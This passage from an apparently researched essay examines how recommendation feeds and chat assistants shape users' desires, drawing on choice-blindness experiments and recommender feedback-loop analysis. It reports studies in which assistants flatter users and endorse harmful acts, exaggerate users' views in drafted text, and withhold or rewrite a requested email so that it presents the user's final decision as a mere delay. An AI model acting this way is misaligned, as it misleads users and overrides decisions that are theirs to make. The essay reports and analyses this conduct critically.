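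The explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional on swapped trials as on ordinary ones. Some cannot have been true, because they praised a feature, such as dark hair, that only the substituted face had. Others must have come from the original choice, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman claimed to have chosen her for her smile. Many were too general to fit one face better than the other. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may also invent their reasons when nothing has been swapped. Their data allow this but do not establish it, because an invented reason and a true one can sound alike.

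Choosing a face has no consequences, and people might be more alert when the choice matters to them. Researchers in Sweden therefore secretly reversed people's questionnaire answers on moral and political issues and asked them to defend the reversed views. Many did, and in the political study some also changed how they intended to vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the political version in Buenos Aires shortly before the run-off in Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants marked how far they agreed with 12 statements, and an experimenter swapped the sheet for one with some answers reversed. Participants noticed 40% of the reversals they had to justify, and thought they had made the mistakes themselves. They noticed more of the reversals when they had agreed or disagreed strongly.

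The experimenter then added up the false answers and showed participants that the total put them on the other side. None of those who had named a candidate changed their vote. In an online version with about 3,000 participants, 5% of those with altered answers switched, compared with 3.9% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who did not switch often said they had strong feelings against the other party, or that the questions had missed what they cared about. It was easier to change their stated reasons than their choice of candidate. An assistant could likewise give Ana new arguments for the coast without making her want it any more.

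The most serious challenge to choice blindness is that people may notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran the experiment on a computer with colour photographs and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, they picked out 83% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had widened at the swapped pictures even when they did not object. Ten participants never objected at all, and nine of those said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of the ten also said they had knowingly made up reasons for choosing those pictures.

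Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of covert detection. It is strong evidence for their colour photographs, but participants had to guess which picture had won a higher rating in a photography contest rather than say which one they liked. In a second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white faces like the original ones, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had still widened at swaps that they neither objected to nor identified later. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or some part of the brain may have registered a mismatch without their being aware of it. Grassi and colleagues favour the first explanation, and accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks.

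*The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2023) had already argued that politeness is a poor explanation, because earlier studies found no link between choice blindness and a tendency to give socially desirable answers. Politeness is also a hard way to explain the paper's own experiment. When the researchers simply swapped the faces, participants accepted the wrong one 77% of the time, although they could press an on-screen button to say that they preferred the other. On other trials, the researchers made the cursor veer to the wrong side but then showed the face the participant had chosen. Participants rejected it 59% of the time, with high confidence. If they had been hiding what they knew, they would have had no motive to reject the face they had chosen. They seem instead to have inferred their choice from where the cursor went.

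The 13% figure therefore probably exaggerates how often people miss a swap, though they are unlikely to notice every one without saying so. In Ana's case, noticing a change and going along with it would be almost as worrying as not noticing. Her assistant might tell her that she "always wanted to live by the sea" when she had only once said that it might be nice. She could feel that this was slightly off, assume that the assistant had kept better track than she had, and start explaining why it was true.

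### Wants they no longer remember

Ana's account also depends on her remembering what she wanted before the feed filled with houses. The most relevant evidence comes from an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973), which Nisbett and Wilson describe. High-school students gave their opinions on busing children to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, they discussed it in groups of three who had agreed, joined by a fourth student whom the researchers had given persuasive arguments for the other side. He was very successful, and most of those who had favoured busing ended up against it.

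The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, warning that they had the first questionnaires and would check. Students who had not been through the discussion remembered their opinions accurately. Those who had changed their minds remembered having held roughly their new opinions all along. On average, the students who had favoured busing recalled having been against it. No student reported that the discussion had changed his position, and most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

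Ana's months of chats with her assistant resemble that discussion, except that the assistant begins by agreeing with her. If her memory works as the students' did, she will remember her earlier mild liking for the coast as close to her present longing, and she will sincerely say the assistant only helped her see what she had always wanted. She would then underestimate the influence of both the assistant and the feed. A dated diary entry or an old message to a friend would be better evidence than her memory.

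Memory does not always fail so badly. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 women's faces looked on a ten-point scale. The researchers then showed participants their ratings again, with three altered by three points, and asked for reasons. Participants noticed about 41% of the alterations. Later, they were told that some ratings had been false and asked for the originals. They recalled the exact number 46% of the time, whether or not it had been altered, and gave the false number in only about 3% of altered cases. When they were slightly off, though, they tended to err toward the false rating.

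*From change blindness to choice blindness*, from the group that ran the original card trick, reports instead that people often remembered the swapped choice as their own. The warning may explain the difference. Participants who knew that some of their ratings were false had a reason to try to remember what they really thought, and they usually could. Ana may remember her earlier, milder liking if someone gives her a reason to doubt that she has always felt the way she does now.

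### When choosing changes the want

The shopper with the stockings was wrong about a cause, and the students who changed their minds about busing were wrong about what they used to think. Both could still have been right about what they thought when they were asked. Ana could make both mistakes and still be right that she wants to live by the sea. A different problem arises if the false choice changes what she wants. Her report of what she wants will then be accurate, but only because the want has changed to match it.

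Taya, Gupta and colleagues looked for this change in 25 people in Singapore (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014). The participants chose between pairs of faces and later rated every face separately. When they had explained a real choice, they rated the chosen face 0.91 standard deviations above the rejected one. When the faces had been swapped and they had unknowingly explained choosing the one they rejected, the gap was only 0.38. Their liking had moved towards the rejected face, though on average they still preferred their original choice. About two weeks later, the gaps were 0.58 and 0.55, with no real difference between them. For pairs they had chosen between without explaining, the gap on the first day was 0.68. So giving reasons for a real choice seems to strengthen the preference for a while, and an assistant that asks Ana why she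 loves the coast may have a similar effect.

Vogel and colleagues had people choose again from the same pairs at the end of the session. If the cursor had gone the wrong way and made people reject the face they wanted, they were less likely to pick that face the second time. After a plain swap, any shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence that swaps change what people want is therefore weaker than the evidence that people overlook swaps, and in Singapore the change did not last.

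Researchers have studied for much longer whether real choices change what people want. In the usual design, which dates from the 1950s, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. There are two standard explanations. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable about having given up something good, and they relieve the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't so good. According to self-perception theory, people who are unsure of their feelings infer what they like from what they do. Ana might notice how long she spends looking at harbours and conclude that she must love the sea. If the feed fills her evenings with harbours, it also produces the behaviour she bases that conclusion on.

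In 2010 M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this design can find a change where there is none. Izuma and Murayama (2013) explain the objection in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Suppose Ana rates two harbour towns at 7 out of 10. Ratings are never exact, and her real liking is 6.5 for the first and 7.5 for the second. When she has to choose, she will probably take the second because she likes it slightly more. When she rates the towns again, her ratings are likely to be closer to 6.5 and 7.5. The gap has grown from zero to about one point, and a researcher would report that choosing the second town made her like it more. But her liking never changed, and the choice only revealed a difference that her first ratings had missed.

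Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment 10,000 times with imaginary people whose true preferences stayed fixed, and the chosen items still rose relative to the rejected ones. The usual comparison with easy choices, between a liked and a disliked item, doesn't solve the problem. Dissonance theory predicts little change after an easy choice, but the statistical error would also produce little change, because the first ratings have already shown which item the person prefers. Izuma and Murayama conclude that researchers should stop using the design and retest the old findings.

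One remedy is to have people choose before they know what the options are, so that the choice cannot reflect their preferences. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) describes a study in which Tali Sharot and colleagues did this. Participants believed that two options would flash up too briefly to see, but that they could still choose the one they liked by intuition. The flash actually contained only dummy options, and the researchers revealed the real ones after the choice. Participants then rated the option they had "chosen" more highly than before, but their ratings did not rise when they believed that a computer had made the choice.

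Nakamura and Kawabata found the same effect with computer-generated faces. After twenty people chose blindly between faces, their liking for the chosen ones rose, while their liking for the rejected ones did not change significantly. The effect disappeared when other participants tried to pick the face they liked less, or the rounder one. In a final experiment, participants' liking for the chosen faces rose even after the researchers told them their choices had been random.

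Timing may explain why this last result seems to conflict with the finding about the computer. In Sharot's experiment, the participants for whom the computer chose never thought the choice was theirs. In Nakamura and Kawabata's, participants first made what they believed was their own choice, and learning the truth afterwards did not undo the effect. If so, telling Ana now that the feed was behind her choices may do little to weaken a desire that grew while she thought they were her own. A feed that offers her six harbour houses and lets her pick may also strengthen her desire more than one that openly picks for her. But these are small experiments on trivial preferences, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over to a wish to move house.

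In the illustrative model of amplification, a system that returned Ana's want unchanged did not strengthen it. The blind-choice experiments suggest that such a system could do so by repeatedly asking her to choose, if each choice she believes to be her own adds a little to the want. Part of the growth would then come from her, or at least from her belief that she was the one choosing.

### Making up one's mind

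All these experiments treat what people say about themselves as a report that a researcher can check. The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people who say what they think or want are often making up their minds, not just reporting. He builds on Gareth Evans's observation that someone who is asked whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about armies and alliances, and doesn't search her mind for the belief. Her conclusion about war is also her answer about what she believes. Moran thinks that a person can often settle what she wants in a similar way. If a friend asks Ana whether she really wants to move, she can think about the rents, the winters, her job and the people she would leave behind, and conclude that she does. Her answer doesn't just describe a desire she already had, because she partly made up her mind in reaching it.

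Moran contrasts this with learning about oneself from evidence, as a psychologist might. A woman in therapy may become convinced, from her behaviour and her analyst's interpretations, that she feels betrayed by someone. Yet when she considers whether that person did betray her, she may conclude that they did not. She knows about her feeling as she might know about someone else's. For Moran, such knowledge can be perfectly accurate, but something is still wrong because the attitude does not depend on her own reasons.

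This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the stockings study that Ana has no special authority over what she wants. The shoppers were bad at explaining why they had judged one pair to be the best, but they still made that judgement themselves. Ana, too, can be wrong about what drew her attention to the coast and still be better placed than anyone else to decide whether to want it. As Moran recognises, the reply covers only desires that depend on reasons. People get hungry whether or not they judge eating to be worthwhile, and Ana's small pleasure in the next picture of a harbour may be closer to hunger than to a considered plan.

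The card trick is a harder case for Moran. A participant who says she chose the photograph for the woman's dark hair is making a false claim about the past. Her praise of the hair may still not be a misreport, since she may be deciding as she looks at the face what is attractive about it. But if she would have decided just as firmly about the other photograph had she been holding it, her decision shows little about her beyond a readiness to find reasons for whatever is in her hand.

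Ana's situation raises a further difficulty. On Moran's account, she should answer the question of whether she wants to move to the coast by looking at the world, but much of what she sees of the coast comes from the feed and the assistant. Suppose everything they have shown her is true. The rents are low, the light is beautiful, and people who moved there say they are happy. The feed has left out the people who moved back after one winter, because she never stopped to look at them. She weighs what she has seen, concludes that she wants to go, and means it. Someone who had seen a fair sample of life on the coast could go through the same steps and reach the same conclusion, so nothing in the act of making up her mind distinguishes the two cases.

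She could ask whether the sample was fair, but that question is about how the feed selects what it shows her, and she cannot answer it by deliberating about the sea. She needs outside evidence, such as a search that isn't based on her history or a weekend there in January. Moran's account can explain why the conclusion is hers to draw, but it does not guarantee that she had what she needed to draw it well, and he does not claim that it does.

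His distinction is still useful for judging what an assistant does. An assistant that gives Ana the rents, including the bad ones, leaves her to decide whether to move. One that tells her "you've always been someone who needs the sea" offers her a finding about herself, based on its record of her chats, and invites her to accept it as the woman in therapy accepts her analyst's. The finding may be correct, but if Ana decides to move because of it, she has let a description of her desires replace thinking about whether the move is worth making.

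## What chat assistants do to their users' views and choices

Over the year, Ana's assistant described her to herself, but it also agreed with her about the coast, raised the subject in chats where she hadn't mentioned it, and wrote her resignation letter. Researchers have tested versions of all this on people, though mostly with opinions and quarrels, which are smaller matters than moving house. Whether a person ends up with their own view or the assistant's depends a good deal on what the assistant adds. Agreement can change how firmly a person holds a view without changing the view itself. Help with wording can make a view look stronger than it did in the person's own words. If the assistant also supplies ideas, the person may end up defending a position they would not have reached alone.

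### Agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how readily 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, side with the user. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only cases where the forum had decided that they had. The models sided with the user in 51% of these disputes. Another 6,560 statements described doing something harmful, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a clear position on a harmful act, they endorsed it 47% of the time.

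Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and ScienceAlert repeats the phrase in an Associated Press story. The 49 is a gap in percentage points. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the underlying figures. When replies to the requests for advice took a clear position, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 87%. The gap is 48 points, but the models endorsed the action more than twice as often. The 49 seems to be the average of this gap and the 51 and 47 from the other two sets, although the preprint lists no human replies to the harmful statements.

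These percentages also leave out replies with no clear position, which were the majority for every model and for the human advisers. Across all replies to the requests for advice, humans explicitly endorsed the person's action about 12% of the time and the models about 25%, a gap of 13 points instead of 48. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so the models are now old. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that sycophancy has declined across model generations but has not disappeared.

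Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to see how agreement affects them. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

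People who discussed their own conflict with the agreeable version of the model rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to the critical version. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points on being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points on willingness to make amends. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, half of those who had read agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read critical ones. People still rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the agreeable model more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

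The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement affected them just as much. A warm tone made no detectable difference to how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Agreement had more effect on those who thought the adviser was objective.

The resulting view is still recognisably the person's own. Someone who half believed they were right to leave the sibling out ends up surer of it than they would have been after criticism. It is harder to say how much of that certainty came from the assistant, because the critical version was not neutral. It was instructed to regard the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In the terms of the amplification model, the experiments compare a g above 1 with a g below 1 but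 do not test an exact mirror, where g equals 1. The one-point difference could come mostly from the agreeable version raising people's confidence or mostly from the critical version lowering it.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. If so, it may be hard to build an assistant that returns a view unchanged, because someone who tells their side of a quarrel and hears no objection may think the assistant agrees.

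The agreeable version was more realistic than the critical one. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations, both endorsed users about as often as it did. The agreeable version brought up the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical version did. An assistant can leave out the other side without saying anything false. Ana's assistant could strengthen her wish to move by never asking whom she would miss.

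### Wording

Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to help them write, so they may no longer express their views entirely in their own words. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied how this affects political opinions. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults responded to three propositions each by rating how far they agreed, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and the participant edited it until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the participants' own paragraphs and the edited AI paragraphs, as well as the people they imagined had written them, without knowing that AI was involved.

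With AI help, the same writers came across as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Readers also found the paragraphs much more informative and thought the writers were less angry and better educated. All three companies' models shifted most ratings in the same direction, and some distortion remained even when the AI only rewrote a full paragraph the writer had supplied.

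Most writers said they wouldn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. On average, they rated this 35 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. But when given an AI-written paragraph, they edited it only 23% of the time, usually very slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

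They may have been right about that. The 4.5 points are measured against the writer's own paragraph, which may understate the view of someone who finds writing hard. AI made writers who had sounded unsure seem about 18 points more confident, but added less than 3 points for those who had sounded very sure. Some of the hesitant writers were probably firmer than they sounded. Others may have been unsure, and for them the AI paragraph expressed a confidence they didn't have. The readers' ratings can't separate these two groups, and the writers' approval may not either, since people in the choice blindness experiments readily defended questionnaire answers they had never given.

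In a follow-up with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, once before editing and again before choosing. They edited no more than writers who saw no notice, and preferred the AI paragraph about as often. Röttger and colleagues infer that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference. That seems fair for general warnings, but a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence in their own paragraph has gone too far.

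Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly help either. The researchers had more success when they generated several paragraphs and used models trained on readers' ratings to pick the one that would come across most like the writer's own text. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But the writers had liked seeming clearer and more confident, and this method weakened that effect. The share of cases in which they preferred the AI paragraph fell from 59% to 49%. Given the choice, users might well pick an assistant that exaggerates over one that is faithful.

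Röttger and colleagues measured how the writers came across, but did not test whether the writers' own opinions changed. In a linked system, their opinions could change later. If an assistant with a memory records an exaggerated paragraph as what the user thinks, the next round starts from the stronger version. Ana's resignation letter may be more definite about leaving than she was when she asked for it, and she and the assistant will both have it on file.

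### Ideas

The writers in that study had set out their reasons before any AI text appeared, but many writing tools offer suggestions while the person is still thinking. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied people writing about whether social media is good or bad for society. When a writer paused, typically for two seconds, a model based on GPT-3 and set to favour one side suggested how to go on. The researchers interviewed 19 writers straight after the task while replaying each writer's session, and also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions.

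The writers spent much of their effort judging suggestions instead of thinking up points and finding words for them. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they thought, and set a direction that the writers then developed themselves. They did not notice this influence and felt fully in control because they could always change the text. In the logs, writers who had seen suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that the writers had accepted directly.

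Some of that link may come from the writer's influence on the tool. The tool bases its suggestions on what the person has typed, so it may suggest a topic because the writer was already heading there. Better evidence that assistants influence people's opinions comes from earlier experiments by Maurice Jakesch and others, which Bhat and colleagues cite. In these, opinionated writing assistants changed both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards, often without their noticing. If people are randomly assigned an assistant that praises social media or one that criticises it, a later difference between the two groups must come from the assistants.

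A view that an assistant introduces is easier to trace than one it strengthens. If Ana's assistant suggests that she keep bees and she takes to the idea, her old messages will show that the idea came later, because they never mention bees. If the assistant instead strengthens her liking for the sea, her old messages will mention the sea and seem to prove that the wish was hers all along. But they show only that she already felt some longing for the coast, not how much the assistant added. Being easier to trace does not make the wish to keep bees any less her own, just as the lawyer's wish to paint does not belong to the colleague whose question prompted it.

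AI text can also change the views of people who only read it. Röttger and colleagues asked 7,996 new readers how far they agreed with various propositions, before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than unassisted ones. The difference was not significant when the AI had done little to change how the writer came across, but it was 2.9 points when the AI had changed this a great deal. These are small shifts from a single paragraph. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

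An assistant that remembers its user may also replace the user's new view with an old one. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where the assistant's accumulated picture of the user overrides what the user now asks for. This is roughly the opposite of sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user has just said.

Yang had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated company founder about concerns with taking the company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies provided an email that announced this decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 supplied one that presented the decision as a pause or a delay. The earlier conversation seems to matter a lot. In a separate scenario about rehiring an employee, five of the models wrote every message Yang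 requested when there was no earlier conversation, but some of them often refused or stalled when the request went against what they had discussed.

Yang tested what people do with such a letter in an experiment with 360 US adults, using scripted replies instead of a live model. Participants imagined that they had invested in a startup and, with the assistant's help, wrote to other investors in its favour. After a setback, they withdrew and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Three-quarters of these 60 sent it, including 11 who still said their final intention was to cancel.

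For those 11, the letter carried out a decision that was not theirs. The other 34 who sent it are harder to classify, because they apparently no longer said they wanted to cancel. The letter may have persuaded them that suspending was wiser, or they may have changed what they said they wanted to match what they had just sent. It is also doubtful how much the first decision was their own. The money was imaginary, and all 360 participants chose to withdraw, which suggests the scenario gave them little reason to do anything else.

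Ana could run into the same trouble if she changed her mind. Suppose she decides to stay in the city and asks the assistant to write a letter turning down a flat by the harbour. Because it has a year of notes about her love of the sea, the assistant might write that she needs a little more time. If she skims the letter and sends it, she will have reopened a decision she had already made.

### Everyday conversations

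Experiments can show that an assistant can change people's views, but not how often it does. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which Anthropic collected over one week in December 2025. They asked whether a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make "inauthentic" value judgements, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

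A value judgement is inauthentic, in their sense, if it is not true to the person's own values. By values they mean guiding principles that hold across many situations, not passing preferences. In their example, someone who believes that a forest matters is deciding whether to support a development that would clear it. While talking to an assistant, the person comes under pressure without noticing it and starts to think that economic needs should override protecting the environment. A change in the other direction would also count, since the test is whether the judgement fits the person, not whether it is a good one.

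To apply this definition, a researcher would have to know what the person valued beforehand, and a single conversation rarely shows that. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured whether users handed moral or personal judgements over to Claude, which is easier to see. In a typical case, a user describes their partner and Claude says the partner is "toxic". Handing over a judgement is at most a warning sign. The user might have reached the same verdict alone, and someone who never asks for a verdict may still drift away from their values over many chats.

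Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, after a filter had removed purely technical ones, and the researchers checked its ratings against human judgements. These are the approximate rates at which conversations had the potential to distort each thing:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 2,100 |
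| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,000 |

Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 9.5% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed some potential for distortion, though only about 0.6% contained signs that it had happened. Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?" and requests such as "write this for me". Some asked 50 to 100 times or more in a single conversation for the next message to send a love interest, and Claude supplied the words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before sending.

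Anthropic looked separately at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, values or actions. Approval fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on a distorted value judgement or in a way that didn't fit their values, but it stayed high when users had acted on false beliefs. People who rate conversations may not be typical users. In the same sample, distortion potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons that Anthropic cannot identify.

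In about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives a message that Claude had drafted or coached them through. Many regretted it immediately, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my intuition". This is the closest these studies come to people reporting that a machine's words had replaced their own will. But many of the messages had led to rejection, blocking or a worse quarrel, and someone whose message worked had no reason to come back and disown it. "It wasn't me" may be accurate, or it may be what people naturally say about a message that went badly, even one they wrote themselves.

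Anthropic was also studying its own product. It has access to conversations that outsiders lack, and it published results that do not flatter Claude, but user privacy makes the work hard for anyone else to check. Its researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell what the user had wanted before it, and usually could not tell what the user did afterward. They mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

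### Missing evidence

None of these studies followed the same people's wants over months of use. The experiments on agreement and writing mostly lasted a single sitting, and the Claude study covered single conversations. Anthropic calls for interviews with users, analysis across many sessions and randomised trials.

To find out how the assistant affected Ana, someone would have needed to record how much she wanted to move before she first mentioned it, several times during the year, and again some months after she stopped using the assistant. The last measurement would show whether any increase had lasted. A small rise in certainty after one chat is probably harmless if it fades overnight. If it lasts, and the next chat adds to it, a year of such chats could account for most of her desire to move.

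## Measuring how much of a desire is due to the system

Even if someone had recorded every week for a year exactly how much Ana wanted to move and what her feed showed her, the record might not be enough to tell whether the feed had strengthened her desire. A desire that grows on its own can change over time in the same way as one that a system strengthens.

### Why watching is not enough

In the earlier model of amplification, each round moves a want a fraction a of the way back to its resting level x0, and a system with exaggeration g adds b(g − 1) times the want. Ana has a = 0.1, x0 = 1 and b = 0.3. Ben, another invented user, has the same feed, with g = 1.2, but it has no effect on him, so his b is 0. He has loved the coast for years, and his resting level is 2.5. A wet holiday put him off, and he is slowly getting over it (a = 0.04). Both begin the year with a want of 1, and then:

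Ana: x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1(1 − x(t)) + 0.06x(t) = 0.96x(t) + 0.1

Ben: x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.04(2.5 − x(t)) = 0.96x(t) + 0.1

The equations for Ana and Ben are the same, so both desires rise from 1 to 1.06 to 1.12, reach 2 after about 27 rounds and settle at 2.5. Yet the feed caused all of Ana's increase and none of Ben's.

A longer record would not help, because any number of rounds yields only two numbers, 0.96 and 0.1, and there are three unknowns (a, b and x0). For almost any b, some values of a and x0 will fit the record. It even fits a user who reacts against the feed (a = 0.02, x0 = 5, b = −0.1), whose want would eventually double if the feed stopped.

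Switching the feed off separates Ana from Ben. If it stops when both wants are at 2, Ana's falls to 1.9 in the next round and Ben's rises to 2.02. After ten rounds, hers is at about 1.35 and his is at 2.17. Reducing the exaggeration from 1.2 to 1.1 would also work, but the difference would be smaller: Ana's want would fall to 1.96, while Ben's would still rise to 2.02. An old diary might be enough on its own. If it showed that Ana's resting level was 1 before she used the feed, and nothing else had changed that level, then a would have to be 0.1 and b 0.3.

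Engineers have the same difficulty when they study a machine while its controller is running. According to *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), identification is not feasible if the feedback rule is constant and nothing disturbs the loop from outside. Ana's feed is like this, since it always returns 1.2 times what she wants. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example of quantities an engineer could work out with the controller disconnected but not with it running. Whether the engineer can work them out depends on what she already knows about the machine and its controller, and on which inputs she can disturb. The diary is knowledge of this kind. Switching off the feed is a disturbance, but a gentler one can be enough. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX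 Systems* (2025) proves that, for a common class of systems, adding a small signal makes data from a running loop informative enough, provided the signal is varied enough.

A recommender also has to separate users' tastes from the effects of its own recommendations. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a toy film recommender that learns from reactions to the films it recommends and wrongly infers that two users have the same tastes. Picking films at random avoids this mistake, but few people would put up with random recommendations.

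Outsiders usually cannot experiment on a platform's feed. In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) study when outsiders can measure the feed's effect without doing so. In their model, what people watch depends on what they watched and what the platform recommended in the previous step, plus outside shocks, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin that sends people to cryptocurrency videos. The platform's recommendations depend on what people are watching now and on its own previous recommendations. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove that an auditor can work out the effect of recommendations if shocks hit in two successive steps, and that one shock is in general not enough.

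The auditor can measure the system's influence because the platform has a memory. Suppose a television drama about a fishing village makes some users keener on the coast, and storm damage on the news puts them off again a week later. Their feeds still partly reflect the earlier enthusiasm. The auditor can compare them with users who are equally keen today but whose feeds contain fewer harbours, and see what each group does next. In the illustrative model, Ana's feed has no memory, so two users with the same want always get the same recommendations. Even if outside events changed what users wanted, the auditor could not find anyone with the same want as Ana but a different feed.

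The proof also assumes that anything before the previous step matters only through things the auditor has measured. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue that these measurements can include lasting habits. That is reasonable for clicks, but a slow change in Ana's resting level would be hard to include, because nobody measures it. Their test on real data used avocado prices and sales.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

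Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, used shocks to study Amazon. Someone shopping for winter gloves might click on a recommended hat. Counting that click as caused by the recommendation overstates the recommender's influence, because people who want gloves often want hats too, and the shopper might have searched for one anyway. They call a click that would have happened anyway a convenience click, and one that would not have happened without the recommendation a causal click.

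To separate clicks caused by a recommendation from clicks that would have happened anyway, researchers looked for days when visits to one product suddenly rose at least fivefold while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed roughly constant. Suppose a page for gloves normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click on a recommended hat. Then a television programme sends 1,000 extra visitors to the gloves. Direct visits to the hat do not rise, so there is no sign of new interest in hats, but clicks on the recommendation go up by 30. The recommendation therefore leads about 3% of visitors who weren't looking for a hat to click on one. At that rate, it accounts for at most about 3 of the 12 clicks on a normal day.

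Those invented figures match the study's overall result. Using nine months of browsing by 2.1 million people, Sharma, Hofman and Watts found more than 4,000 suitable shocks and estimated that at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. The estimate applies only to people who respond to shocks, and someone who buys a book because its author was on television may not be a typical shopper. About 30% of the Amazon page views in their data came through recommendations, and their estimate is close to what they would expect from an experiment on a Latin American shopping site, where recommendations raised page views by 5% to 9%.

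This is a useful correction for anyone who credits the feed with every house Ana opened. But it is about clicks, and it takes the shopper's interest in hats as given, even if last winter's recommendations helped create that interest. A convenience click may also affect a desire. Ana might have found a particular house by searching, but opening it could still have made her a little keener to move if choosing a thing makes people like it more, as the blind-choice experiments suggest.

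### Subtracting the system

In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) try to remove a recommender's influence from ratings it has already affected. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of people's true ratings and the recommender's contribution, and try to recover the true ratings from a single snapshot. They admit that this is impossible without strong assumptions, since any rating could be true or due to the system.

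"Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" assumes that the site recommends items similar to those a person has already rated, that people accept recommendations with a constant probability α, and that the recommender's effects are too weak to dominate everything else. These assumptions let it treat the ratings as a set of separate patterns, such as a liking for war films, and calculate how much feedback has strengthened each one. A pattern with true strength s appears in the data with strength s / (1 − αs²). If α is 1, a pattern of strength 0.5 appears as 0.67, and one of 0.9 appears as 4.7. Solving the formula for s gives the true strength of each pattern.

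The calculation depends on α, which they choose instead of measuring. They set it to 1 for every real dataset because that makes the recommender's effects easiest to see. So the method cannot distinguish Ana's situation from Ben's. It assumes that everyone is more or less like Ana and calculates what she must have wanted.

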